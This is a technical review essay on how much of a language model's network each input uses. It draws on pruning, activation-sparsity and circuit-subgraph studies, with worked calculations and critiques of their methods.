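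This is good evidence that a skill can depend on a small share of neurons, but the 1.5 per cent is not the active fraction for a whole prediction. The researchers thinned out only the middle and late MLPs, used only prompts that the model answers correctly, and left in place whatever arithmetic prompts have in common. They also chose the types of rule by eye, so a neuron that matches a rule may do more than the rule describes. Because the heuristics work together, arithmetic seems closer to a case where a token needs many small contributions than to one where it needs a single skill.

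### A lookup table of shallow circuits

The whole model can also be viewed this way, as a giant lookup table whose entries are shallow circuits. The circuits are shallow because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can run in sequence in a single pass. On this view, a fast parallel computation recognises the type of problem and selects a suitable circuit, and circuits can pass results to each other. This would explain why language models often try one stock strategy after another on a hard problem and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

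The capacity limit also applies to such a table. If each circuit needs a thousand weights of its own, a model with a trillion weights can hold at most a billion entries.

A more basic objection is that circuits could be much shorter than the full depth of the network and run in series, with the result of each determining which comes next. Logic gates are very shallow circuits, and enough of them can carry out any computation, so a model made of simple parts can still do complicated things. The number of layers doesn't limit a model that writes out its reasoning either, because every new token starts another pass, and attention gives that pass access to internal results from earlier positions as well as to the text. If circuits run in long chains, one input could use many of them.

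### Cutting one skill out of a model

If each skill had its own neurons, one could make a specialised model by deleting the neurons for unneeded skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this on small networks and a language model in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

They began with a version of the parity task in which some subtasks combine others. They trained 40 networks on four simple subtasks together with the combination of all four, and 27 learned the combination. Of 40 networks trained on the combination alone, with the same number of examples of it per step, none learned it within two billion examples. A likely reason is that the network first works out the simple parities and then combines them, which is far easier than finding the parity of 16 bits directly. If so, the combined skill has no separate circuit, because it uses the circuits of the simpler ones.

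Next they trained networks on two unrelated families of subtasks and tried to keep one while removing the other. They deleted the neurons whose removal least affected the skill they wanted to keep. Accuracy on that skill dropped quickly, but a little retraining restored it. In some networks, they could still recover part of the unwanted skill after pruning as far as the wanted skill allowed. Other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated cleanly, so the two skills don't have to be entangled. When they trained the networks further with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, the networks became easier to prune and the unwanted skill did not come back.

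Their language model was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and its narrow task was predicting Python code. They compared deleting the parts estimated to matter least for Python with deleting parts at random. In one comparison they removed half of the MLP neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, then retrained on Python. After 5,365 steps, the version pruned by importance was back at the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned version had a loss of 1.301.

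This result needs some care because retraining can rebuild what pruning destroyed and hide differences between neurons. Before the retraining, the version pruned by importance was better, so the neurons were not interchangeable. The estimates of importance were also poor for the residual stream, where their correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.80 for neurons. The experiment does show that this method found no block of "non-Python" parts that one could remove without much harm.

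For a given size and amount of data, pruning the general model and then retraining it still gave a small Python model with a lower loss than training one from scratch or using distillation, though Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. In a similar comparison on recognising handwritten even digits, only pruning consistently reached 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The general model evidently contains something that a specialised one can use, even if it isn't in a separate set of neurons.

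Skills can be distinct without having units of their own. Suppose a network stores the signals of two skills, s and t, in two dimensions of the residual stream, x = s + t and y = s − t. A later layer can recover both exactly, because s = (x + y)/2 and t = (x − y)/2. If only the first skill is active, with s = 1 and t = 0, then x and y are both 1. Setting y to zero makes the later layer compute ½ for both skills, so the first is weaker and the second appears when it should be absent. Each skill has its own direction, but both skills use both dimensions. Ordinary training rewards only a low loss, and this arrangement achieves as low a loss as one that gives each skill its own dimension.

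### Evidence from larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much clearer separation in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct continuations, such as "the key", which is followed by "is", and "the keys", which is followed by "are". For each task, they estimated which 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons contributed most to choosing the right continuation.

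Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the other prompt in the pair and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points if the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points if they were not. The neurons for language were the most selective. Disrupting them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains.

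These findings are compatible with the pruning experiments. Han and colleagues disrupted a thousandth of the neurons, which tests whether those neurons are necessary for a task, whereas a specialised model must keep a set that is sufficient for it. Their ranking also places neurons that distinguish the two prompts of a pair above neurons that are equally necessary for both. Even the 3.0 per cent overlap between domains is at least thirty times what two random sets of that size would share. A model could use distinct neurons for the decisive step of each task and a large set of shared neurons for the rest.

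Siam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, reports that in models specialised for mathematics or code, pruning the neurons least selective for the task consistently worked better than pruning at random. Deleting the most task-specific neurons, about 10 per cent of the total, made performance collapse completely. These results conflict with the idea that importance is spread evenly, but again they mainly show that some neurons are necessary for the task, and the same neurons could be essential for other tasks too.

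*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) comes closer to testing sufficiency. In these models a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The researchers scored the neurons inside the experts by their importance across several domains and removed the lowest-scoring ones. Six models retained 95 to 104 per cent of their original performance with 90 per cent of the neurons, 90 to 98 per cent with three quarters, and 44 to 88 per cent with half. This was static pruning, in which one set of neurons had to serve all the domains, so a single domain might need far fewer.

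### The complex-systems objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the search for circuits rests on a mistake, because large models are complex systems with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules. A driver often cannot explain why he picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. Much of what a model does may be hard to explain for the same reason.

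Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that an advanced model is too complex to compress into an explanation that a person can keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough to capture the model's behaviour, it should be possible to build a vastly smaller model that does the same. A short explanation can cover the common cases, but much of a model's complexity handles rare ones, where the risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons.

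*The limited upside of interpretability* raises the worry that the interaction between an advanced AI system and its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that in general no method predicts the interaction more efficiently than running it.

The compression argument is convincing for a model as a whole, but it does not show how much of the model one input uses. A telephone directory has no short summary, yet finding a number takes only one line of it. Similarly, in the quantization model the list of skills is endless, but each token needs only one. The argument applies to a single input only if the prediction depends on a very large number of small influences. Suppose that 100,000 units all push towards the predicted token. If they push equally hard, the top 1 per cent supply 1 per cent of the total. If the push of the k-th strongest unit is proportional to 1/k, the top 1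 per cent supply 62 per cent. Both cases involve a great many weak contributions, but a small circuit is a reasonable approximation only in the second.

Interpretability researchers have replied to this kind of scepticism in general terms. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He concedes that interpretability has no success story in AI safety yet. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, stresses in *on optimism for interpretability* that every weight and activation is open to inspection. This makes experiments far easier than in neuroscience, but a fully visible system may still have no short description. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* answers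 more directly that researchers keep finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful.

One can measure whether that trend continues. If models consist of many narrow circuits, a small set of parts should reproduce the full output distribution for an input, keep working when someone rewords the prompt, and account for the model's behaviour in odd cases as well as typical ones. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the set should keep growing as the test becomes stricter, and each new wording should bring in new parts. The Chinchilla result favours Hendrycks and Hiscott. The arithmetic neurons and the separation between domains favour narrow circuits, but the researchers scored them by accuracy or the logit of the right answer, which are much looser standards than matching the full output distribution.

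Specialised models provide a different test. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark note that if a model's generality comes from many task-specific circuits, it should in principle be possible to move the circuits for one field into a smaller model that is just as competent in that field. If the generality comes from a single unified algorithm, narrow models may never be as strong as general ones. Such an algorithm would not fit either side of the dispute very well, because it could have a fairly short description and still use most of the network on every input.

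## How many neurons are active on each input

The most direct way to measure how much of a network an input uses is to run the network and record which neurons respond. This gives the number of active neurons for each token in a model of any size, but it does not show what those neurons compute.

### Exact zeros in ReLU models

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted nonzero activations in transformers that use ReLU. Their main language model, T5-Base, was trained to fill in gaps in text and has 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Before training, about half of them are active on any token, because random weights give ReLU positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, about 3 per cent are active, or some 92 neurons per layer, though the average varies between layers from 1.1 to 12 per cent. In a trained image model, 6.3 per cent of neurons were active.

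A neuron whose activation is exactly zero adds nothing to the residual stream. Skipping it leaves the output distribution unchanged, so total variation, KL divergence and the other measures of change are all zero. If removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero, then an inactive neuron is certain not to be needed on that token. This property is called exact activation sparsity, and it gives the cleanest evidence about the active fraction.

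Different tokens activate different neurons. Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of T5-Base at 409,600 token positions. A few neurons were active at about half of the positions, while 93.5 per cent were active at less than a tenth of them. Even the least active neuron responded at about 0.001 per cent of positions, or roughly four, so static pruning could not have removed any neuron without affecting the layer's output.

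Wider MLPs had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller percentage of the total. Deeper models were also sparser, and many of the middle layers in a 32-layer version had less than 1 per cent of their neurons active.

Sparse activity is good evidence that few neurons run on each token, but it gives little reason to think that training sorts a network's work into separate, meaningful circuits. When Li and colleagues trained image models on completely random labels, which leave no real categories to learn, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in every layer were active. They also found sparsity with random images and with an unlimited supply of random data. They suspect that the training process causes this sparsity, because in a simplified model the first gradient steps tend to push activations down.

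### Choosing heads and neurons in advance

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, also counted attention heads. They ran OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, twice on each input. In the first pass they recorded which heads and MLP neurons produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. Performance on language modelling and a range of other tasks stayed about the same when they skipped up to 80 per cent of the heads and 95 per cent of the MLP neurons for a given token. Since the MLPs have twice as many weights as attention, skipping both maximum shares at once would skip 90 per cent of the weights. Liu and colleagues put the total at about 85 per cent.

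Heads skipped on one input could be necessary on another, a pattern called contextual sparsity. In one example, a head that could be skipped spread its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, while the heads that mattered focused on a few relevant words.

Like the search for subgraphs, this test runs the full model first, so it saves no computation. A speedup requires knowing which units are needed before computing them. Liu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network for each block, using full passes on 500 text samples as examples. This network predicts from the vector entering the block which units will have large outputs. The predictor must be very fast, since an MLP in OPT-175B takes only 0.2 milliseconds, while the standard search methods they considered take more than 4 milliseconds. The residual stream changes so little between consecutive layers (the cosine of the angle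 between the two vectors is about 0.99) that the predictor can choose the next layer's units while the current layer is still running.

With these predictors, average accuracy did not drop until sparsity reached 75 per cent, and the model generated tokens about twice as fast as with an optimised standard program. Skipping 85 per cent of the MLP neurons while leaving attention intact gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 10.80 on Wikipedia text, compared with 10.82 for the full model. Choosing units from each token's initial vector, before attention had mixed in any context, reduced accuracy even at 50 per cent sparsity, so the neurons needed for a word depend on the text around it.

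### Small values instead of zeros

OPT uses ReLU, but most later models have a gated MLP, which computes

u = W_u x,  g = σ(W_g x),  i = u ⊙ g,  output = W_d i.

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has one entry in the up-projection u and one in the gate g. The product of these two entries is the neuron's activation, which is its entry in i. The function σ is usually smooth, for example SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z), and a gated MLP with SiLU is called SwiGLU. For negative z, ReLU returns 0 but SiLU returns a small negative number, such as −0.27 for z = −1 and −0.03 for z = −5, so with SiLU an activation is hardly ever exactly zero.

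According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *CATS Blog*, nearly 99.9 per cent of neurons have nonzero values in models of this kind, such as Llama and Mistral, but many of those values are close to zero. The lab's method uses a sample of text to choose a cut-off for each layer, then sets smaller gate values to zero. When half of the gate values were set to zero, without retraining, performance on eight evaluations fell by about 1.5 per cent.

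Approximate activation sparsity treats neurons with tiny contributions as inactive, so the active fraction depends on how much change in the prediction one will accept. Ignoring thousands of these contributions may visibly change a prediction, even though ignoring one does not.

### How much small activity a model can lose

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, applied a single rule to thirteen models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their top-p rule takes a vector v and keeps the smallest set K of entries for which

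Σ |v_i| over K ≥ p · Σ |v_i| over all entries.

The rule keeps the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and sets the others to zero. For example, the absolute values of the entries 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps the first two entries and removes the other 60 per cent. With p = 0.9, it keeps three and removes 40 per cent. Even when p is fixed, the number removed varies with the input, because it depends on how the total is spread across the entries.

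They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which a model retains at least 99 per cent of its original performance, here its average accuracy on nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They measured it for each vector in the MLP separately, and also for the input and the activations together ("all inputs" in the table). The figures are percentages removed, for models without instruction tuning:

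| Model | Activations (i) | Gate (g) | Up-projection (u) | Input (x) | All inputs (x and i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 23 | 33 | 29 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 29 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 42 | 42 | 43 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 53 | 42 | 51 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 26 | 37 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 28 | 31 | 37 | 39 |
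| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 47 | 17 | 29 | 42 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71 | 40 | 43 | 39 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61 | 37 | 43 | 48 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72 | 48 | 52 | 47 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 40 | 52 | 54 | 59 |

The first column of figures is the one comparable with the ReLU results. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 48 per cent of its neurons on a typical token and Gemma 3 27B about 26 per cent, both far more than the 5 per cent in OPT-175B. The figures in the input column are for dimensions of the residual stream, not neurons.

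Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity. They also reach their critical sparsity at a lower p, so they can do without a larger share of both their neurons and their total activation. The trend is clearest in Gemma. In Qwen, the 3B model tolerates more sparsity than the 7B and 32B models, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to how unevenly width and depth grow across that family.

A larger model can need more neurons on each token even when they are a smaller share of its total. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers of 6,912 neurons and needs about 89,000 of them on a token. The 27B model has 62 layers of 21,504 and needs about 345,000, nearly four times as many.

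Critical sparsity also depends on training and task. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the critical sparsity of Gemma 3 27B's activations from 74 to 84 per cent, but lowered it in four of the six Qwen models. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, critical sparsity ranged from 51 per cent on one multiple-choice task to 83 per cent on another. A threshold chosen on one kind of text may therefore fail on another. In mixture-of-experts models, the same kind of sparsity occurs inside each expert the router selects, in addition to the sparsity that comes from using only some of the experts.

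Szatkowski and colleagues regard their values as lower bounds, since thresholds fitted to each layer might remove more. But 99 per cent of average accuracy is a loose standard, because a reduced model can get some questions wrong that the full model got right, and others right that the full model got wrong, without any change in the average. The study also leaves attention intact, unlike the work on subgraphs that include attention edges.

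### Whether the largest activations matter most

A neuron can have a large activation and still matter little to the output. Another neuron may cancel its effect, as h₂ partly cancels h₁ in the four-neuron network. Later layers may be insensitive to the direction it writes to, or other neurons may supply the same information. But a small activation can matter if later layers are sensitive to it.

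Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, therefore rank neurons by their estimated effect on the output. If x is a neuron's activation and F is the log probability of the next token, the standard estimate of what the neuron contributes is

x · ∂F/∂x.

A neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.1, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 scores 1. The estimate is for removing one neuron at a time. Removing many changes the activations and gradients of those that remain, and may change their order of importance. To allow for this, Song and colleagues add a correction of

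½ |x| · √(Σ (∂F/∂x_k)²),

where the sum covers all neurons k in the same layer. They tested the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers with a score called BLEU. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the same share of MLP neurons and attention heads active in every layer:

| Share active | Ranked by magnitude | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected estimate |
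|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
| 60% | 15.8 | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| 80% | 17.0 | 7.8 | 27.8 |
| 100% | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

The corrected estimate is clearly the best of the three here, but the uncorrected one is much worse than magnitude, so gradients alone don't solve the problem. It is hard to see why the correction helps so much. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction on its own ranks neurons by magnitude. The squared gradients add up to the square of that root, so at most 400 neurons in a layer can have a gradient larger than a twentieth of it. For the rest of Llama's 14,336 neurons per layer, the correction is at least ten times the original estimate. By this formula, the corrected ranking should be close to the magnitude ranking, but their scores in the table are far apart.

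Song and colleagues report up to 70 per cent sparsity with less than 5 per cent loss, but they measure the loss in BLEU points rather than as a share of the full model's score. Llama-3-8B with 40 per cent of its units active loses 4.9 points, which is 18 per cent of its score, and Gemma-2B with 30 per cent active loses about half of its score. By the 99 per cent standard, Llama-3-8B would need 70 per cent of its units. With 80 per cent active, it scores higher than the full model, so its answers have changed. Losses were larger on other tasks. With half of its units active, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77 per cent accuracy to 35 per cent on a test of how two sentences are related, which is close to guessing because each question has three possible answers.

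Results for removing neurons by magnitude also conflict. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B lost much of its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, when they removed fewer than 20 per cent of its neurons this way. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B could do without 52 per cent on average across nine tasks, including PIQA. One probable reason is that Song and colleagues recorded the output of the activation function, which in a gated MLP is the gate rather than the finished activation. The gates of Llama 3.1 8B tolerate only 28 per cent sparsity. Removing attention heads as well could account for some of the remaining difference.

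### A share counted over a whole test set

*Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Model Utilization Index, which is the share of all neurons used at least once across a test set, rather than the fraction active on each input. A neuron counts as used when it is in a small, fixed top share of its layer, ranked by how much each neuron's output directly raises the logit of the token the model produces.

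Across eight models with about 7 to 9 billion weights, the index was lower for models that performed better. Cao and colleagues fitted the curve

index = 26.049 − 3.534 ln P,

where P is the average performance in per cent. For a perfect score the formula gives 9.77 per cent, which they suggest may be a minimum for how much of a model its tasks require.

The researchers fix in advance what share of neurons counts as used on each token, so the index can reflect only how much the selected sets differ from token to token. The minimum of 9.77 per cent therefore does not mean that an ideal model would use that share of its neurons on an input. It is also an extrapolation from a few models on particular tests, and the index grows with the amount of text. In the same models, the index was about 1 per cent on HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, and 10 per cent or more on the much larger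 MMLU exam. The better models have a lower index, which might mean that they reuse the same neurons for more problems, but this is weak evidence of how many neurons they use on a single input.

### Prediction and batches

Skipping half of the neurons doesn't make a model twice as fast, because finding out which ones to skip takes work. In a gated MLP, each of the three matrices takes about a third of the work. Computing every activation first uses two of them, which limits the speed-up of the MLP to 1.5 times. Computing only the gates first uses one, and if half of the neurons then drop out, the speed-up is again 1.5. A predictor can avoid this work but makes mistakes. In *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Deja Vu to Llama-2-7B, which has gated MLPs, and the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.8 to 27.0 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Their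 own method, which uses adjustable thresholds, reached 44.8 with about half of the MLP neurons active. Szatkowski and colleagues recommend dropping small entries of the vectors that enter each matrix, because those entries are already known without a predictor. They put the practical speed-up from activation sparsity at about 1.3 to 1.5 times.

A second limit comes from processing many tokens together. The hardware loads a neuron's weights if any token in the batch needs them, so the batch needs the union of its tokens' sets. If each token uses a share a of the neurons, independently of the others, a batch of B tokens uses

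1 − (1 − a)^B.

If each token activates a = 5 per cent of the neurons, 8 tokens together use 34 per cent of them and 32 tokens use 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent. With a = 26 per cent, as in Gemma 3 27B, 8 tokens already use 91 per cent. The same holds for the tokens of a single prompt, so a model can use few of its neurons on each token and still use most of them over a paragraph.

Real tokens do not activate neurons independently, so the union is smaller. First, some neurons are active much more often than others. Suppose that a tenth of the neurons are each active on 41 per cent of tokens and the rest on 1 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but 32 tokens use only about 35 per cent of the neurons, because the frequently active ones overlap across tokens and most of the rare ones are never active. Second, similar tokens activate similar sets of neurons. If the 32 tokens fell into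 four groups and every token in a group activated the same neurons, the union would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

Liu and colleagues found that the union of active units in OPT-175B grew more slowly than the number of inputs, and took this as a sign that some units are used far more than others. The uneven firing rates in T5-Base are better evidence, because the union also grows more slowly than the batch when tokens are independent. Yang and colleagues found evidence in Llama-3-8B that similar text produces similar activations. They replaced the beginning of one text with the beginning of another and compared activations in a middle layer more than a thousand tokens after the shared part ended. Activations were more similar when the shared beginning was longer, although their statistical model explained only 12 to 17 per cent of the variation. Putting similar inputs in the same batch,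 as Liu and colleagues suggest, should therefore save some computation.

*Polar Sparsity* (2025) reports that as batches grow, more MLP neurons are active for at least one sequence, while the sparsity of attention heads stays stable. Much of attention's work is reading stored information about earlier tokens, and each sequence has its own store. Skipping a head for one sequence therefore saves work even if another sequence in the batch needs it. Exploiting this made large batches run up to 2.2 times as fast.

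## How small a part of the network reproduces a prediction on ordinary text

Most tests that accompany counts of active neurons check only whether a model still chooses the right answers, and many leave attention intact. In two studies from 2026, Kervadec and colleagues applied a stricter test to more of the model. Using sentences from Wikipedia articles, they removed operations of every kind from the forward pass and measured how much the next-token distribution changed, in total variation. In their January preprint, *Sparse or Dense?*, they concluded that language models generally compute densely. In their May study, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, they reported that about 0.1 per cent of the operations was enough to recover the most likely next token.

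### Two rules for choosing a subgraph

Both studies use nearly the same graph, in which the nodes are token vectors and the edges are the operations that feed into them. An MLP edge carries the output of one MLP at one position, an attention edge carries what one head moves from one position to another, and a residual edge carries the existing vector forward unchanged.

The rules for choosing edges adapt a method from Ferrando and Voita (2024), *Information Flow Routes*, for tracing a single prediction back through a model. The method scores each edge by how close its vector is to the sum it helps to form, then divides that score by the total for all edges into the same node. It needs only one pass through the model. On 50 examples of a standard task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for a search that tests edges by replacing their values.

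In January, Kervadec and colleagues replaced this score with the plain size of the vector:

1. Run the full model and record the vector v that each edge carries.
2. Score each edge by ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries.
3. Start at the last token's final vector, from which the model computes its prediction. Keep every incoming edge whose score is at least a threshold τ, and move to the nodes that those edges come from.
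4. Repeat this at each new node until the kept edges lead to no more nodes.
5. Run the model again with all other edges set to zero, and compare the two output distributions.

They repeated the procedure with 15 thresholds. A lower threshold keeps more edges, but the number that remain varies from one input to another.

In May, Kervadec and colleagues divided each size by the total for the node:

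score of edge e = ‖v_e‖₁ / (the sum of ‖v‖₁ over all edges into the same node)

They also replaced the threshold with a best-first search. The search keeps a list of available edges, which at first contains only those into the final node. It repeatedly moves the edge with the highest score from the list to the subgraph. If that edge starts at a new node, the search adds that node's incoming edges to the list. It stops when the subgraph reaches a set size.

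| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights | 10, with 7 to 14 billion weights |
| Score of an edge | Size of its vector | Size as a share of all edges into the node |
| Choice of edges | All connected edges above a threshold | Highest score first, up to a set size |
| Subgraphs per input | 15 | 26, of which 17 have at most 1% of the edges |
| Inputs | 5,000, averaging 20 words | 5,000, averaging 40 words |

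### Which change explains the reversal

In the January study, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the subgraph grew, with no sudden drop at any size. Both studies included the model OLMo2-7B. In the January study, its subgraphs at one threshold contained 30 per cent of the edges on average and recovered at most the tokens that make up the top 20 per cent of the probability. In the May study, subgraphs with 1 per cent of the edges recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability. This is a better match with a thirtieth of the edges, so the difference between the two headline results is not explained only by one describing the most likely token and the other the whole distribution.

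The best-first search cannot be the cause. If both rules used the same scores, the search would take every available edge above a given threshold before any edge below it, so it would first collect exactly the subgraph that the threshold rule keeps. The search lets the experimenter stop at any size, but it does not find better edges.

The finer grid of small sizes matters more, because the steep part of the May curve lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent of the edges, and a coarse set of thresholds could easily miss it. But a finer grid does not explain why 30 per cent of the edges did so badly in January.

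The longer inputs could lower the percentages somewhat, but by far too little to explain a thirtyfold difference. When the number of tokens doubles, the number of attention edges roughly quadruples, while the numbers of MLP and residual edges double. A subgraph that kept every MLP and residual edge would then make up about half as large a share of the graph as before.

The most likely explanation is the new score. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the vectors in Llama 3.1 70B and found that the residual stream grows rapidly from layer to layer. The outputs of the attention and MLP components grow too, though more slowly. A single threshold on size therefore favours late layers, where all the vectors are larger. Two nodes with made-up sizes show the effect, if the late residual edge leads down to the early node:

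| Edge | Size | Share of its node | Order by size | Order by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late residual | 900 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Late MLP | 80 | 0.08 | 2 | 5 |
| Late attention | 20 | 0.02 | 3 | 6 |
| Early residual | 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| Early MLP | 4 | 0.40 | 5 | 3 |
| Early attention | 1 | 0.10 | 6 | 4 |

When only four edges can be kept, the January rule keeps all three late edges and drops the early MLP, even though that MLP makes up 40 per cent of its node's input. The May rule keeps all three early edges. Each component rescales the vector it receives, so a change in an early layer that is small in absolute terms but large in relative terms can affect everything after it.

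This explanation fits the May finding that the most useful small subgraphs consist mainly of early edges, but it has not been tested. Kervadec and colleagues compared their new score with four others, all of which relate an edge to the node it feeds, but not with the raw size used in January. Comparing the new score with raw size on the same sentences, using subgraphs of the same sizes, would show whether the explanation is right.

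The January rule's subgraphs were better than random ones of the same size. The May subgraphs also beat a random baseline that takes MLP and residual edges before any attention edges. Beating a random choice is evidently weak evidence of how close a rule comes to the smallest possible subgraph.

### The core and the refinement phase

In the May study, the smallest subgraphs reproduced almost none of the model's output. The error dropped steeply as the subgraphs grew from 0.01 to 1 per cent of the edges, a range that Kervadec and colleagues call the construction phase. They identify a minimal core within this range, at about 0.1 per cent. In the refinement phase, above 1 per cent, each added edge makes little difference.

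The core is meant to be the smallest subgraph that recovers the tokens making up the top k per cent of the probability, with k set to 1. In practice, the top 1 per cent is usually just the most likely token. Recovering that token is much less than recovering the full distribution, because a core can rank the right token first and still give it the wrong probability.

Once a subgraph recovers the top 10 per cent, each further slice of probability multiplies the number of edges by about the same factor, and going beyond 60 per cent takes roughly ten times as many edges as the construction phase. The 60 per cent mark has some practical meaning, because a common way to generate text is to choose each token at random from the most likely ones that together make up about that share of the probability. By that standard, about 1 per cent of the edges might be enough for good text, but 0.1 per cent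 would not be.

The sizes at which the phases begin depend partly on how the graph is built. In a model with 32 layers, any route from a token's initial vector to the prediction has 64 edges, two for each layer. A sentence of 50 tokens gives about 1.27 million edges, so a subgraph with 0.001 per cent of them has 13, too few to reach the input. Some of the sharp improvement just above 0.01 per cent probably comes from connecting the prediction to the words of the sentence.

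Kervadec and colleagues describe the core's composition in most detail for Qwen3-14B. About 80 per cent of its edges are in the early and early-middle layers. Of all the core's edges, about 50 per cent are attention edges, 30 per cent residual edges and 20 per cent MLP edges. Larger subgraphs have a higher share of late-layer edges and of attention edges, and the researchers infer that attention plays a key role in refinement.

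Some of that rise is unavoidable. In the example graph, for 100 tokens and 32 layers of 32 heads, only 9,303 of the 5,022,103 edges are MLP or residual edges. A subgraph with 1 per cent of the edges must therefore be at least 81 per cent attention, whatever the model does. The share of early layers also has to fall as the subgraph approaches the full graph, which has about the same number of edges in every layer. Showing that late attention is especially important for refinement would require comparing its growth with the growth that these edge counts already make necessary.

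To test whether a subgraph was necessary, Kervadec and colleagues removed its MLP and attention edges and left the rest of the model intact. Removing fewer than 0.01 per cent of the edges changed the output little, but beyond that point the output quickly became very different. The chosen edges are therefore important to the full model, though other subgraphs might reproduce the same prediction.

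The 0.1 per cent is only an upper limit on how much is needed to reproduce the top token. Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to erase part of what is in the residual stream. A rule that selects by size may therefore keep both the original information and the vector that erases it, even when the prediction depends on neither.

Kervadec and colleagues used zero ablation, and a less disruptive replacement might allow a smaller core. In their main experiments, they cut an attention edge after the head had divided its attention among all the positions, so the strength of a kept edge still depended on positions outside the subgraph. They tried one variation, cutting edges before that step so that the head divided its attention among only the remaining positions, and the results were consistent with the main ones.

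All the text was short and in English. Longer tests would take a lot of computing time. For one model with 13 billion weights, scoring the edges for 5,000 sentences takes about four and a half days on a single graphics processor, and checking the resulting subgraphs takes about 66 days.

### A thousandth of the edges and a third of the MLPs

A core with 0.1 per cent of the edges sounds like a thousandth of the computation, but the edges are very unequal. The 100-token example shows how much. The following figures are a calculation, not a result from the study. They apply the proportions reported for Qwen3-14B to the example graph:

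| Type of edge | In the full graph | In a 0.1% core | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5,012,800 | about 2,511 | 0.05% |
| MLP | 3,101 | about 1,004 | 32% |
| Residual | 6,202 | about 1,507 | 24% |
| All | 5,022,103 | about 5,022 | 0.1% |

The MLP total is 31 layers times 100 positions, plus one for the last layer, where only the final position affects the prediction. Nearly a third of these MLP applications are in the core. The overall percentage is tiny almost entirely because the core keeps only one in 2,000 attention edges.

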